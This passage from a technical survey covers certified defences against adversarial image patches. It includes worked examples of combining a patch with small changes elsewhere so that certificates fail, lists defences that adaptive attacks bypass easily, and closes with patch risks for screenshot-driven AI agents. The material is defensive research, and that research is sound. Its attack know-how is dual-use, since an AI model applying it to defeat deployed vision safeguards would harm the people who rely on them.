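| Two squares, 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

Splitting a 2% patch into two halves lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17.4 points, although the attacker controlled the same number of pixels. According to *MRCert*, neither PatchCURE nor a leading voting defence could certify any 224 by 224 image against two larger patches of 48 by 48 pixels each. *ViP* was the first paper to study certified detection against two patches.

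An L0 certificate assumes nothing about the shape or number of patches, because it allows the attacker to change any r pixels. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the pixels among many small models, so that each pixel affects only one vote. If the winner leads by 60 votes to 33, an attacker who changes 13 pixels can narrow the lead to 47 against 46 but cannot reverse it. The proof also holds if the attacker alters those same pixels in the training data. However, the certificates cover few pixels. The median on CIFAR-10 was 13, about half of a 5 by 5 patch.

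### A patch combined with small changes elsewhere

A certificate against patches and another against small L∞ changes do not together protect against an attacker who uses both. For example, suppose a linear classifier's score is the sum of four pixel values minus 1.5, and the label changes if the score falls below zero. An image whose pixels are all 0.6 has a score of 0.9.

| Attack | Altered image | Score |
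|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| One-pixel patch | (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| L∞ budget of 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.1 |
| Both | (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | −0.3 |

The second and third rows show the worst cases for their threat models, so both certificates are valid, but the attack in the last row still changes the label.

The result depends on how much of each attack the threat model allows. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) studied an attacker who must divide one budget between two kinds of change. In the example, half of the patch's change plus half of the L∞ change lowers the score by only 0.7, so the label does not change. The paper proved that a linear classifier that resists each of several Lp attacks also resists such mixtures, but that a non-linear classifier may not. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial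 Perturbations* (2022) criticised the shared budget as an unreasonable limit on the attacker and instead added the two changes at full strength. This version fits the patch problem better, since placing a sticker does not reduce an attacker's ability to alter the remaining pixels.

Even random changes outside the patch can help an attacker. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches alone had a 46.11% success rate against ResNet-18. Adding one of three kinds of random noise to the image raised this to between 77% and 78%. Transformers were far more resistant, but the success rate against Swin-Tiny rose from 0.67% to 10.75% with one kind of noise. Noise causes some errors without a patch, so these increases don't measure only the interaction between the noise and the patch.

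PatchCleanser, PatchCURE and *MRCert* all assume that pixels outside the patch keep their original values. If an attacker also makes small changes elsewhere, masking the patch no longer produces the same image as masking the clean original, so the 666 checks, which covered only clean pixels, no longer apply. In principle, a defender could repair PatchCleanser's proof by certifying each of the 666 masked images against every small change within the norm budget. The rest of the proof would then work as before. But at the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed for randomised smoothing, this would take about 20 hours per original image. The small error probabilities of the 666 smoothing certificates would also add up.

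### Certified detection and HiCert

Unlike certified recovery, certified detection guarantees only a warning when a patch causes a wrong label. Most detection methods, like *Minority Reports*, check whether predictions disagree when the image is masked in one place at a time. *CrossCert* (2024) instead cross-checks different recovery defences.

The masking approach cannot certify an image that the classifier gets wrong under even one mask. Suppose a sign shows a limit of 50, but the classifier predicts 100 when one mask is applied. An attacker can put the patch under that mask and try to make the classifier predict 100 under every other mask too. All the predictions would then agree on the wrong limit, and the defence would raise no alert.

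*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, which closes this gap by using the classifier's confidence. HiCert warns if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one or has confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies a clean image if every wrong masked prediction has confidence below τ.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier return a wrong label. Some mask hides the whole patch, so the prediction and confidence under that mask are the same as on the clean image, and the attacker cannot change them. If that prediction is correct, it differs from the attacked label, which triggers a warning. If it is wrong, its confidence is below τ, which triggers a warning even if the prediction agrees with the attacked label.

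The proof also covers clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that such images are dangerous under the older rule. A misread cliff warning might trigger an alert at first, but an attacker could add a patch that suppresses the alert and keeps the wrong label. Of the 8,751 ImageNet images their classifier got wrong, only one had the correct label under every mask, so the older rule could certify almost none of them.

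The table gives results on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the pixels. The classifier's accuracy without any defence is 82.5%.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Correct with no warning | Wrong clean predictions that trigger no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 1.3% |

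HiCert reaches a certified accuracy of 82.0%, but at that threshold it raises a warning on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier gets right, compared with 16.0% under the older rule. A defence that always warned would certify everything and be useless. HiCert therefore suits a system that can send doubtful images to a person, where a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm. For a system that has to act on most images, correct predictions without a warning matter more, and HiCert does worse than the older rule in that column at every threshold in the table.

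The gain for systems that can tolerate the warnings also appeared in tests with real patches. In one ImageNet test, HiCert with τ = 0.8 caught every successful attack on 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for the older rule. On German traffic signs, HiCert raised certified accuracy from 74.3% to 91.7%.

### Images that may already contain a patch

*MRCert* certifies the label of an image that may already contain a patch by treating the original image as a patched version of the received one. Replacing the patch with the original pixels would restore the original, so if the output is the same for every patched version of the received image, it must also be the output for the original.

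Proving this is difficult because a patched version of an already patched image can contain two patches. *MRCert* therefore applies different rules to inputs that look clean and inputs that look patched:

1. If the label of the whole image stays the same under every pair of masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks join it, and return that label.
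3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label survives any two further masks, and return that.
4. If there is no such pair, return the label of the whole image.

An image that stops at step 1 gets a certificate if its label also survives every set of three masks. An image that stops at step 2 gets a certificate if some mask's label survives any three further masks. Images that stop at later steps get no certificate.

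In a test on 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, the attack fooled the undefended classifier every time. *MRCert* returned the correct label for 49.0% of the patched images and certified it for 24.8%. PatchCURE returned the correct label for 62.2% but could not certify any of those labels. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for a user who only wants the best guess, while *MRCert* identifies some of the answers that no single patch could have changed.

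Even this certificate assumes that the input differs from a clean image by at most one patch of the expected size. Like other certificates, it can also be valid for a wrong label.

### Images with several labels

A street scene may contain a dog, a bicycle and several people, and a multi-label classifier should report all of them. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing certified defence, in this case PatchCleanser, to each one. This adds little computation because every class uses the same masked images.

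The certificate gives the number of answers that no patch can change. This number sets lower bounds on precision (the share of reported objects that are present) and recall (the share of present objects that the classifier reports). Average precision is precision averaged over different levels of recall.

Counting every uncertified class as lost overstates the attacker's power. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. Although none of the three classes has its own certificate, one patch cannot be in both places, so at least one class will still be detected and recall is at least 1/3. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 classes, this argument raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%.

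The table gives average precision for patches covering about 2% of the image:

| Data | No defence, clean | PatchDEMUX, clean | PatchDEMUX, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

The large gap between clean and certified results probably arises because MS-COCO contains many small objects, which two masks can easily hide. For patches covering 32% of the image, certified average precision fell almost to zero.

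### Object detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and a segmentation model labels every pixel. Jacob and colleagues note that certified robustness is harder to define for these tasks than for classification. A patch may move a box, remove it or create a new one, and the pixels under a patch may have no recoverable label. Even so, Maksym Yatsura and co-authors adapted band voting to segmentation in 2023, and DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified defences for detectors.

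Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared these two with nine defences that have no proofs. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. Most of the tests measured how well the detectors found people when a patch was meant to hide them. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of their combined area.

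The table gives average precision over the 11 detectors under attacks that ignored the defence, and summarises the results of attacks that accounted for it.

| Defence | Approach | Average precision | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | generative model | 76.5% | weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | segments the patch | 76.1% | largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | detects the patch | 75.9% | affected |
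| Local gradient smoothing | smooths sharp textures | 71.6% | easily bypassed |
| SAC | segments the patch | 60.9% | easily bypassed |
| Jedi | looks for high entropy | 58.9% | relatively robust |
| Zmask | looks for extreme activations | 56.7% | relatively robust |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.2% | relatively robust |

Local gradient smoothing failed here, as it did on ImageNet, because the attacker can make the patch smoother. Jedi and Zmask held up better because a patch that avoids high entropy or extreme activations is also less effective, although both defences started from much lower scores.

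The results for PAD and DIFFender call for more caution. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a complex segmentation model that makes gradients hard to optimise, and DIFFender's to randomness. Both are known causes of gradient masking, so an attack that replaces or averages the gradients might succeed. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image.

Defences trained on typical patches had trouble with natural-looking ones, such as pictures of dogs. Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differ from typical ones in their overall distribution, not in their fine detail as earlier work had assumed. Retraining three defences on the new dataset raised average precision by about 15 points, but such defences still depend on training on similar patches.

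DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker scored lower than the best defences without certificates. With one patch and the YOLOv3 detector, their average precision was 68.5% and 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet and 32.2% without a defence. These scores were measured, not certified, using an attack that was not adapted to the defences. They show how much precision a certified defence can lose against ordinary attacks, but no proof limits how far an adaptive attack could lower NutNet's score. ObjectSeeker also has to be given the number and size of the patches, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

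### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 types of patch and photographed them with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and at five light levels. The patches worked best at close range and when they roughly faced the camera. Without a defence, average precision rose from about 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres. Defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

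Most defences that had worked well on digital images also worked on the printed patches. PAD was an exception because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them. The test covered modest distances and only 540 frames, so it only roughly indicates how the defences would perform on a street.

A printed patch can also break a certificate's assumptions. A sticker that spans 32 pixels at 10 metres spans about 64 pixels at 5 metres, so a certificate with a fixed pixel limit covers that sticker only beyond a certain distance. If the system first crops the image to a traffic sign and enlarges it to a standard size, a sticker on the sign takes up roughly the same share of the picture at any distance, but one held close to the lens does not. A bright sticker can also make the camera lower its exposure and darken the rest of the scene. Even slight darkening violates the assumption that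 only the pixels inside the patch change.

### Vision-language models and agents

PatchCleanser's proof applies to any image classifier, including a vision-language model that answers a fixed question by choosing from a fixed list, without randomness. Free text is harder because two masked views may produce the same answer in different words, and the proof needs an exact rule for when two answers agree.

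An agent that controls a computer from screenshots would need a certificate at every step. PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of images on ImageNet. If the same share of the agent's steps had certificates, and the steps were independent, fewer than 1% of ten-step tasks would have certificates throughout. An advertisement can also cover far more than 2% of a screen, and a mask large enough to hide it may hide the button the agent needs to press.
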